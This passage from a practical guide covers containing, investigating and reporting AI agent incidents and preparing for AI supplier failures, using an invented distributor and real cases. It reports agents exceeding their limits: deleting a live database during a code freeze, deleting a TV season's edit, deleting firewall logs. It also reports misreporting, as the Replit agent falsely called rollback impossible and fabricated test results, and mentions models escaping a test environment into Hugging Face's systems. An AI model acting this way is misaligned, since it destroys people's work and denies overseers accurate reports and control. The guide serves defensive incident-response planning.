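Cut-offs can also stop legitimate work, and people may trigger them on purpose. A malicious customer could submit a hundred false claims to block refunds for everyone else. A separate limit for each customer would make this harder.

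A person should decide when the agent restarts, because the cut-off shows only that the agent crossed a threshold, not whether a snowstorm or a faulty rule caused the extra refunds. If a cut-off at €5,000 reset itself every hour, a faulty agent could still lose €40,000 in an eight-hour day.

### The repair that made Knight Capital's losses worse

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The software followed fixed rules and involved no AI, but the case is a well-documented failure to contain the damage. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

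In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so customers' orders now activated the old code on the eighth server. The old code no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, and lost more than $460 million.

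Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in about a second. But the monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raise an alarm or block orders.

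Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running the old code too, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate procedures for such an incident and should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

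The technicians had attempted a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version of the system. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rollback to "known-good" behaviour, and the Digital Transformation Agency asks for kill switches and rollback that restore the last known safe state. Knight's earlier version wasn't safe, and nobody had tested it before putting it back into use. Disconnecting the servers first would have delayed customers' orders but given the technicians time to discover this.

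The distributor could make a similar mistake by reversing the accounting update while the payment agent is still running. The old software would recognise the old invoice numbers again, but might not recognise invoices clerks entered that morning in the new format. The agent should stay paused until someone has tested both formats.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

Stopping an AI agent doesn't restore what it has already deleted. An agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of the competition show The Challenge, according to sources quoted by the newspaper Aftonbladet and reported in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026). The backup system had also failed, so the makers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage.

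TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sources, since a person may have given the agent too much access or neglected the backup. Either way, a working backup that the agent couldn't access would have saved months of work.

An agent shouldn't be able to change or delete backups with any credential it holds or can find. A second folder on the same server isn't enough. At PocketOS, deleting the live data also made the customer's own backups inaccessible. The distributor could keep a copy in a separate account that none of its agents can access, with a setting that stops anyone from deleting a backup for 90 days.

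The distributor also needs to test its backups. NIST rates creating, protecting and testing backups as a high priority for incident response, but rates most general protective measures as medium. Opening one file from a backup is a weak test, so every three months the distributor could restore the whole ledger on a spare machine, compare the totals with the live version and record how long the restoration took.

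How often the company should make backups depends on how much work it is willing to repeat. With hourly backups, the distributor could lose the records of about 150 actions. It should also keep older copies, because an agent might corrupt records for three weeks before anyone notices. If it kept backups for only two weeks, every copy would contain errors by then.

Restoring a database doesn't reverse events outside it. If the distributor restored its ledger to its midnight state, the morning's 33 payments would disappear from the records, but the suppliers would still have the money. An agent that restarted with this ledger might pay all 33 invoices again. The bookkeeper therefore has to compare the restored ledger with the bank statement before the agent resumes work.

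### When the law requires a stop

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a company to suspend its use of a high-risk AI system if the company has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions. The company must also, without undue delay, inform the market surveillance authority and either the provider or the firm that supplied the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the full text.

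The distributor's applicant-ranking tool is high-risk, unlike its payment agent. Suppose the hiring manager notices that the tool gives low scores to nearly everyone over 50. Under the article, the duty applies once she has reason to consider that the risk exists, even if she can't prove discrimination. The article also refers to suspending "the use of that system", so switching the tool off for only one vacancy would probably not be enough.

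If the company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules that normally bind the provider. These duties start with the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Deciding on a restart

Article 26(5) doesn't set conditions for resuming use, and most of the distributor's agents fall outside it anyway. The finance director therefore needs conditions of her own, preferably ones she wrote before the incident. Suppliers who are waiting for money will press her to restart early, and NIST also recommends applying set criteria to decide when recovery begins. For the payment agent, she could require that:

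1. The technician can explain the errors, or has added a restriction that covers every plausible cause.
2. The bookkeeper has corrected the affected records, and the ledger agrees with the bank statement.
3. The agent correctly handles the invoices it got wrong, as well as a sample of ordinary ones, without access to real money.
4. The agent has new credentials that give it no more access than it needs.
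5. A named person will watch the agent and knows what should make her stop it again.

If the payment agent saved a note in its memory that invoices without zeros are new, correcting the accounting software won't remove the note. The Coalition for Secure AI lists resetting an agent's memory as a containment measure. The technician should copy the memory first, because it may be evidence.

The coalition also recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and approval from leadership at key stages. The distributor could let the agent prepare 50 payments on the first day and have clerks approve each one. At six minutes per approval, this takes five hours. If all 50 are correct, the agent could make small payments alone the next day, with a lower daily limit than before. But 50 correct payments are weak evidence if the original fault affected only one invoice in a thousand, so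 the finance director should include invoices like those that went wrong in the 50.

If nobody finds the cause, she can keep the tighter limits, try an earlier version of the model or retire the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian government bodies that are retiring an agent to shut down its processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose the tools and logs that only it used. The agency's *Statement 41* also requires them to keep the system's compliance records, so they need to secure these before clearing anything.

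Fixing only the known cause of a failure may not be enough to prevent another. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse in the market, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading system used leftover test data. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. If the distributor only restores the missing zeros, the next change in format could cause more duplicates. It would do better to have the payment system hold a payment until a clerk has checked it whenever the same supplier was paid the same amount in the previous 30 days.

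## Preserving evidence and reporting the incident

The technician must explain the duplicate payments before the payment agent can restart, and needs records to do so. Many of these records change or disappear within hours, sometimes because of the containment steps. Revoking a credential can erase the list of what it allowed, and resetting an agent's memory deletes the note that caused its error. The company may also need the records months later to answer a supplier, an insurer, a regulator or a court.

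### What the record of a decision should contain

An ordinary payment log records the amount, the account and the time. This is enough to show that the distributor paid a supplier twice, but not why. The table lists the other information needed to explain why, using as an example the invented incident in which an update dropped the leading zeros from invoice numbers.

| What to keep | Example | Question it helps to answer |
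|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including standing ones | Pay invoices that match an order and a delivery | Did the agent follow a bad rule or break a good one? |
| Inputs and retrieved documents | The invoice, and the ledger entry as it stood at 9:14 | Did the agent have the wrong information? |
| Model version and settings | The exact version, not just the product name | Had the supplier changed the model? |
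| Tool calls and their results | A search for invoice 4711 that found no earlier payment, then a payment | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| The agent's memory | A saved note that invoices without zeros are new | Could the error come back after a restart? |
| Permissions in force | Payments up to €1,000 without approval | Did the agent exceed its authority? |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and the screen she saw | Could the approver have noticed the error? |

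The company should keep copies of the documents, not just links to them, because the linked content can change. A ledger entry that confused the agent at 9:14 may look normal by noon because a clerk has corrected it. The company should also keep a record of what the approver saw on screen. If the window cut off the end of an account number, the database will list the full number under the finance manager's approval even though she never saw it.

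Every entry also needs a reference number that stays with the action when one agent passes it to another. Otherwise the technician has to match entries by time, and if two servers' clocks differ by a minute, a payment can seem to come before its approval.

Organisations rarely lack the space to store these records, but it is harder to justify keeping all the personal data they contain. If each of the 1,200 daily actions takes up 200 kilobytes, six months of records come to about 44 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

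### Copying what disappears first

The early signs of an incident are often scattered and short-lived, and they may be overwritten before anyone notices the harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, gives this as the European Commission's reasoning for the makers of the most powerful AI models, but it applies to smaller companies as well.

Stopping the agent still comes first, because nobody should let a faulty agent keep making payments in order to observe it. Pausing the agent usually preserves its working state, but shutting down the server wipes it, so the technician should pause the agent, copy its working state and only then switch anything off. The items below are listed roughly in the order they disappear.

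1. The text the running agent was working with, its temporary files and the actions in its queue. A restart can erase all of them.
2. The agent's saved memory and its permissions, which containment is about to change.
3. The documents and ledger entries it read, which employees may already be correcting.
4. Logs at the AI supplier and other outside services, which may delete them after a few days or weeks.
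5. The company's own logs, settings and approval records.
6. Bank statements, emails and backups, which normally last for months.

A colleague can write to the suppliers during the five minutes the technician needs to copy the first items. If an attacker is using the agent's credentials, the technician should revoke them before copying anything, and work out the old permissions from the settings in a backup.

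### Logs that the agent can't rewrite

A log is weak evidence if the agent under investigation could have edited it. In the cyber agencies' scenario about security patches, the agent deleted the firewall logs because its credentials allowed it to. The distributor's agents should have no credentials for the log store. The software that passes their requests to the bank and the ledger should log each request before carrying it out, so that a crash can't leave a payment without a record.

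The storage system itself should block changes to records. Many cloud companies sell write-once storage, which accepts new records but stops anyone, including administrators, from editing or deleting them until a set date.

Chained hashes let people check later whether anyone has changed an entry. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. The example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by seven, adds the payment in euros and keeps the last three digits.

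| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €640 | 7 × 0 + 640 = 640 | 640 |
| 2 | €585 | 7 × 640 + 585 = 5,065 | 065 |
| 3 | €575 | 7 × 65 + 575 = 1,030 | 030 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment to €385. The calculation now gives 4,865, so the fingerprint should be 865, not 065. If she replaces that fingerprint as well, the third entry no longer fits, because 7 × 865 + 575 is 6,630, which gives a fingerprint of 630. She would have to recalculate every later fingerprint too.

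The toy rule is easy to cheat, since a payment of €1,585 would also give 065. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint. Even then, someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain or cut off its end. The distributor can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint to its outside accountant every hour.

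A chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether an action never reached the log. The bookkeeper should therefore check that the bank statement and the log contain the same 33 payments.

Organisations eventually have to delete old logs, but a person should approve each deletion after checking that no incident, lawsuit or official request concerns those records. Preferably, this person should not be the agent's owner, because the logs may show the owner's mistakes.

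Once the technician has copied the evidence, the company needs a record of everyone who handles it, which lawyers call the *chain of custody*. An entry might read: "10:31, memory file of the payment agent, copied by the technician from the agent server to the evidence account", followed by the file's fingerprint. Each later transfer gets its own entry. Investigators work on a second copy and leave the first untouched. If someone later claims that the company altered the file, the company can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one.

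### Why running the model again may not repeat the error

Giving the agent the same invoice again may well not reproduce the double payment, even if the model caused the error. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even without this randomness, tiny rounding differences can change the output, depending on what else the supplier's computers are processing. The supplier may also have replaced the model but kept its name. And the ledger has changed, so the agent might now find the first payment.

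The technician can solve the last problem by running the agent on the recorded search results instead of the live ledger, with no connection to the bank. One run is still weak evidence, because even if the agent makes no mistake in 20 runs, its true error rate could be as high as 14%.

The technician could learn more by running the same invoices 20 times with the zeros and 20 times without them. If the agent pays twice in 15 of the runs without zeros and in none of the others, the missing zeros very probably triggered the error. But only the original records can establish what happened on the day of the incident.

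### The Replit agent's wrong answer

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing an AI coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

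The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to a blog post by Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes a press report that credits Replit with the recovery. The agent was wrong in either version, and its claim would have been easy to check. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback function.

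The agent's reports on its own work were also unreliable. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry mentions fabricated test results and fake data, so an investigator should take test results from the software that ran the tests, never from the agent's summary.

A language model produces an explanation of its earlier action the same way it produces any other text, from its training and the conversation so far. It has no reliable access to the process that led to that action. If an angry user asks whether it ignored the instructions on purpose, the wording of the question may influence the answer.

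An explanation can still be a useful lead. If the payment agent writes that invoice 4711 looked new, the technician knows which search to check in the log. If the log shows that the search found an earlier payment, the explanation was wrong and the technician has to look for another cause.

### Repairing without destroying the evidence

Rollbacks can also destroy evidence. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards all later changes, including the "AI conversation context". The rollback that restored Lemkin's data could therefore have removed the record of what the agent had done. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from Lemkin's posts at the time.

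In such a case, the user should export the conversation and copy the damaged environment before the rollback. The distributor should also copy its faulty ledger before restoring a clean one, even though nobody will use the faulty version again. This might take 15 minutes.

Sometimes a company can't delay a repair, for example when the fault is blocking orders for boiler parts during a cold spell. The technician should then write down each change as it happens and keep whatever the repair replaces, such as the old settings file.

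### Deletion duties and the order against OpenAI

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and lets people ask for it to be erased. It makes exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend itself against a legal claim. These exceptions allow a *legal hold*, which suspends the normal deletion of certain records. The hold should be narrow. For the duplicate payments, it could cover that morning's 33 payments, the agent's settings and the related messages, but not every email from every supplier. It also needs a date for someone to decide whether it is still necessary.

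Deleting a record can break a chain of hashes, because the record's hash can no longer be checked. To avoid this, a company can store personal data separately and put only its hash, calculated with a secret random number, in the log. It can then delete the data and the random number later without breaking the chain.

A court can override a company's own deletion schedule, as OpenAI found in 2025. The New York Times and other news publishers, who were suing it for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. In response, OpenAI cited its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws.

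In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, OpenAI still hadn't told the court by May 2025 whether it would preserve the chats at issue without an order. Wang (2025) then directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

The parties later agreed to end this. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to more than 80 listed web domains. The federal rule that lets courts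 sanction a party for losing electronic evidence it should have kept still applied.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of the disputed logs and postponed a decision on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Wang's first question suggests that a company expecting a lawsuit should identify the relevant records early and offer to set them apart, since a vague answer may lead to a much broader order. The case also shows that an AI supplier's promise to delete a customer's data after 30 days doesn't guarantee that the data will be gone, because a court may order the supplier to keep it in a dispute that doesn't involve the customer.

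### When the supplier keeps no logs

Many companies pay for a service under which the supplier stores none of their prompts or outputs. This protects trade secrets and customers' data, but the supplier then has no copies of them to hand over after an incident. Suppliers that do keep logs may delete them within weeks, before a quarterly review finds an error such as a wrong refund.

The distributor should therefore keep its own record of the traffic. It can send all requests to the rented model through a small program on its side that saves each request, the response, the model version and the supplier's reference number. The record will be incomplete because the supplier may not reveal its hidden instructions or the model's full reasoning, and only the supplier knows whether its servers had a fault that morning.

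The contract should fill some of these gaps. It could require the supplier to announce new model versions, identify the version that produced each response and preserve its remaining logs within a day of a written request. A small customer may not get all of these terms, and would then have to rely more on its own records.

### Six months of logs for high-risk systems

Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that use a high-risk system to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. They may have to keep the logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If the applicant-ranking tool stores its logs on the provider's servers, the distributor's contract should state who keeps them and how the distributor can obtain a copy.

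Keeping logs for only the six-month minimum may not be enough if there is a dispute. If a court hears a rejected applicant's case a year later, a distributor that deleted the logs as soon as it was allowed to may struggle to defend the decision. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, have to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years under the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to act legal.

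Under the amended dates in the Official Journal of the European Union, the log-keeping duty in Article 26(6) starts at the same time as the oversight duties, on 2 December 2027 for applicant-ranking tools, and has the same exemption for tools already on the market. The distributor should keep these logs now, because the GDPR may already require it to justify rejecting an applicant.

### Reporting deadlines under Article 73

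*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The table gives the deadlines, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest report |
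|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Broadly, a widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later, so not knowing the cause doesn't justify missing the deadline.

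The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets breaches of fundamental rights narrowly, as those that significantly interfere with such rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The rules still apply when a person makes the final choice, because the draft includes harm the system causes indirectly, such as when an employer considers only the applicants who passed the AI's first check.

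The distributor's ranking tool, which gave low scores to nearly everyone over 50, is a less clear case. One company with 180 applicants may not look like a large scale, but the provider might have sold the same tool to 400 employers. Only the provider can see how widely the tool is used, which is a good reason to inform it quickly. Under the draft, a company that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the company must report the incident itself.

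Article 73 also requires the provider, while it investigates, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the Commission's draft, such alterations could include software updates, changed settings and modified log files. Suspending the tool doesn't alter it, so a company can meet its duty to stop a dangerous system without breaking this rule. The provider would have to tell the authorities before retraining the tool to treat older applicants fairly, but it wouldn't need their permission.

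### Whether these duties apply yet

The guidance is still a draft, as far as public sources show. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments in September 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 24-hour periods in particular could change.

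It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that everything the July amendment didn't postpone has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties of their users, but not Article 73, so providers formally have to report incidents with high-risk systems before the rules that classify those systems apply. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers Article 73. On a strict reading, this leaves Article 73 with little to apply to before December 2027. A provider could still report now, which takes little effort and avoids an argument over the date.

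Other reporting duties are already in force. If an agent sends customers' bank details to a stranger, the GDPR normally gives the company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, whether or not the AI is high-risk. Operators of essential services may have to send an early warning within 24 hours under the EU's cybersecurity rules.

The makers of the most powerful models have separate duties. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. The article's title and summary warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

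### The distributor's first day

The timetable below applies these steps to the duplicate payments, which come to light at 10:20 on a Tuesday. All times are invented.

| Time | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | Pause the agent; note the time and what the supplier said on the phone | Clerk |
| 10:25 | Copy the agent's working text, queue and memory; switch off automatic deletion of logs | Technician |
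| 10:35 | Copy the agent's permissions, then revoke its credentials | Technician |
| 10:40 | Ask the AI supplier and the maker of the accounting software in writing to keep their logs since Monday evening | Finance director's deputy |
| 11:00 | Copy the ledger, the software's old and new settings and the 33 invoices | Technician |
| 11:45 | Calculate the fingerprints, store the copies and start the custody record | Technician, with the bookkeeper as witness |
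| 12:15 | Decide which authorities, insurers and customers to inform, and write down the reasons | Finance director's deputy |
| 13:00 | Begin correcting the ledger | Bookkeeper |
| 16:00 | Write a first account of the incident | Finance director's deputy |
| 17:00 | Limit the hold to the relevant records, set a review date and switch normal deletion back on for the rest | Finance director's deputy |

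At 12:15 the deputy will probably conclude that the company doesn't have to report the incident to an authority, because the payment agent isn't a high-risk system and the money went to suppliers the company already knew. If a payment notice had also included a self-employed driver's bank details and gone to another supplier, the company might have to notify the data protection authority by Friday morning.

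For the 16:00 account, the deputy can borrow from act legal's list for makers of powerful models. Their first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the response so far. A root cause analysis can come later. By 16:00 the technician suspects the missing zeros but hasn't tested the idea, so the account should list the update only as a possible cause.

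## Protecting data and access before a supplier fails

After the duplicate payments, the distributor asked its AI supplier in writing to keep its logs. Such a request is useless if the supplier has closed or no longer wants the distributor as a customer. A *supplier failure* is any event that ends or interrupts an AI supplier's service, from an outage to insolvency or a withdrawal of access. There may be nobody left to ask for the data afterwards, so a company has to copy it while the service still works.

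### How much warning a customer gets

| Kind of failure | Usual warning | What the customer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Access, for minutes or days |
| Retirement of a model | Weeks or months | The model that its instructions were written for |
| Changed terms | Often a few weeks, depending on the contract | An affordable price, a permitted use or a privacy promise |
| Withdrawal of access | Days, or none | The model and anything stored only with the supplier |
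| Government action | Days to months | Permission to use the supplier, even if both sides want to continue |
| Takeover | Often weeks of news reports | The owner and the terms it originally chose |
| Insolvency | None to a few months | The service, stored data and prepaid fees |

One kind of failure can lead to another, such as when reports of a takeover prompt a supplier to withdraw access. A failure can also happen further up the supply chain. The distributor rents its model directly, but its accounting software might contain an AI feature that depends on a company the distributor has never heard of.

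### What to copy besides the ledger

The distributor keeps its orders, invoices and payment records in its own systems. Its agents also depend on material that employees have built up over months, and some of it may exist only on the supplier's servers.

| Asset | Can the distributor export it? | Is it useful elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes, as text | Mostly, but another model may interpret them differently |
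| Workflow logic | Sometimes, often only in the supplier's own format | More as a written description than as a file |
| Customised model | Usually not, if the underlying model is closed | The training examples are useful, the model itself rarely |
| Search index | Often | Only with the model that built it |
| Agent memory | Often, as text | Partly |
| Test set | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | Only while the supplier keeps them | As evidence and as a source of new tests |

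A customised model is a general model that the supplier has adjusted by training it further on the customer's examples. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues point out in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (2026) that a company may control these adjustments while somebody else owns the underlying model. The adjustments are worthless without that model. If the distributor customised its refund agent with 3,000 past decisions, it should keep those decisions because it can use them to train another model. It would be better off with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because it could move the customised version elsewhere if the hosting company allows this.

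Search indexes are easy to export but often useless without the model that built them. The model turns each passage of a document into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with a similar meaning. The same model must turn each question into numbers, because lists from different models can't be compared. The distributor should therefore copy the documents and expect to rebuild the index, which would take a little over four hours for 30,000 documents at half a second each.

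Organisations need to check an agent's memory before reusing it, because its errors can carry over to a new system. For example, the payment agent's false note about invoices without zeros would cause duplicate payments there too.

The test set may be the most valuable item to keep, even though it takes up the least space. The distributor can use 200 past cases and their correct answers, including the invoice for 42 pumps when only 40 arrived, to find out in an afternoon whether another model can do the work.

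### Builder.ai's customers and their code

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, built apps for businesses and advertised its use of AI. It collapsed within days in May 2025. Silicon Canals (2025) quotes a memo in which the chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, wrote that lenders had taken more than $40 million from the company's accounts. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) put the sum at $37 million, which left $5 million. The company couldn't pay its staff, and it broke an agreement with Amazon's cloud business, which had offered a 50% discount on $88 million in overdue bills.

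By the end of the month, Builder.ai's website was blank except for two email addresses, as Combs (2025) reports in *Builder.ai blame game begins after AI start-up goes insolvent*. Someone asked on the company's LinkedIn page how customers would get the code for finished apps they had paid for. StartupTalky's *Builder.ai Bankruptcy* (2025) gives a second-hand account of an education start-up that was locked out of its code.

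Ratia's memo promised to handle data and intellectual property properly, but it isn't clear who was left to do this. The company filed for liquidation in the United States in early June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). Two months later it still had no administrators in Britain, and BusinessCloud (2025) reports that about 200 former employees there couldn't claim state redundancy payments without a case number. British customers probably had as much trouble finding someone responsible.

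Customers that had already downloaded their code and ran their apps on their own hosting accounts could carry on, but those whose code existed only in Builder.ai's account depended on a bankrupt company with an unpaid cloud bill. It is unclear how many customers recovered their code.

The collapse was sudden, but customers had a warning two months earlier, in March, when the founder lost his post as chief executive. A cautious customer could have exported everything then.

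### Windsurf's week of notice

Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, let its users choose among AI models from several companies. In June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity it had sold Windsurf for three Claude models, although Windsurf was willing to keep paying. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), originally Windsurf's own announcement, gives the notice period as less than a week. Windsurf had some capacity from other companies that hosted the same models, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice.

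Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI, a direct competitor, was buying Windsurf. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

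Windsurf's users kept the tool, their code and their settings. Those on the free plan lost built-in access to the three models, but could still use them by entering a key from their own Anthropic account. Windsurf also offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. The OpenAI deal later collapsed, and Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf. Paying users received built-in access to a newer Claude model on 16 July, about six weeks after the cut.

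Users with their own keys were the least affected because Anthropic's quarrel was with Windsurf, not them. The distributor could also open its own account with the company whose model its software uses, even if it rarely needs the account. A separate account wouldn't help if the model company itself failed.

### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

A government can also end a service that supplier and customer both want to continue. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk, and Anthropic received the notice the next day.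 On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different rule, was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

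Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

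Under the order, contractors kept their own documents, instructions and test cases, but they could no longer use Claude for defence work and lost the use there of any customised version that ran only on Claude. Those that kept Claude for civilian customers had to maintain two systems and keep them apart. No contract with Anthropic could have prevented this, because a supplier can't promise that a government will allow its product.

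### Character.AI's chats and their next owner

Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell or license nearly all its assets, free of earlier claims. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the assets included AI models, training data and users' private conversations. In *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, Dupré (2026) puts the number of users at about 21 million, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Their data also included locations and risk scores.

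When Character.AI was being sold in bankruptcy, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer of user data. The judge encouraged an appointment but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states had also set nine conditions for handling user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract.

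*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court hasn't approved either deal yet and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sales around 31 December, 80 days after it filed.

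If the sale of Character.AI goes through, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories because their data moves with the platform, but they can't choose the new owner. Before the auction, Reyes (2026), in *Character.AI Chat Auction*, explained how users could export and delete their data, the surest way to keep it from a buyer. The data of users under 18 doesn't go to the buyer, so teenagers who wanted to keep a conversation had to save a copy.

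These users were consumers, but a company can face the same problem if its AI supplier stores conversations with the company's customers. A supplier that holds less data has less to sell, so if the distributor has its own copy of last year's refund chats, it could ask the supplier to delete its copy now.

### Terms that make it easier to leave

EU financial law has the most detailed rules on leaving a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm needs an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. Its exit plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm will move its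 data to another supplier or back in-house. The firm must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

Article 30 requires the contract to ensure that the firm can access and recover its data, and get it back in an easily accessible format, if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes or loses the contract. The contract must also set out termination rights and notice periods. For critical or important functions, it must require the supplier to keep the service running for an adequate transition period while the firm moves.

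In supervisory statement SS2/21, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to plan for two kinds of exit from important outsourcing contracts: an orderly exit, for example to a cheaper supplier, and a stressed exit after the supplier has failed or become insolvent. A plan that relies on the old supplier's help is fine for an orderly exit but may be useless in a stressed one.

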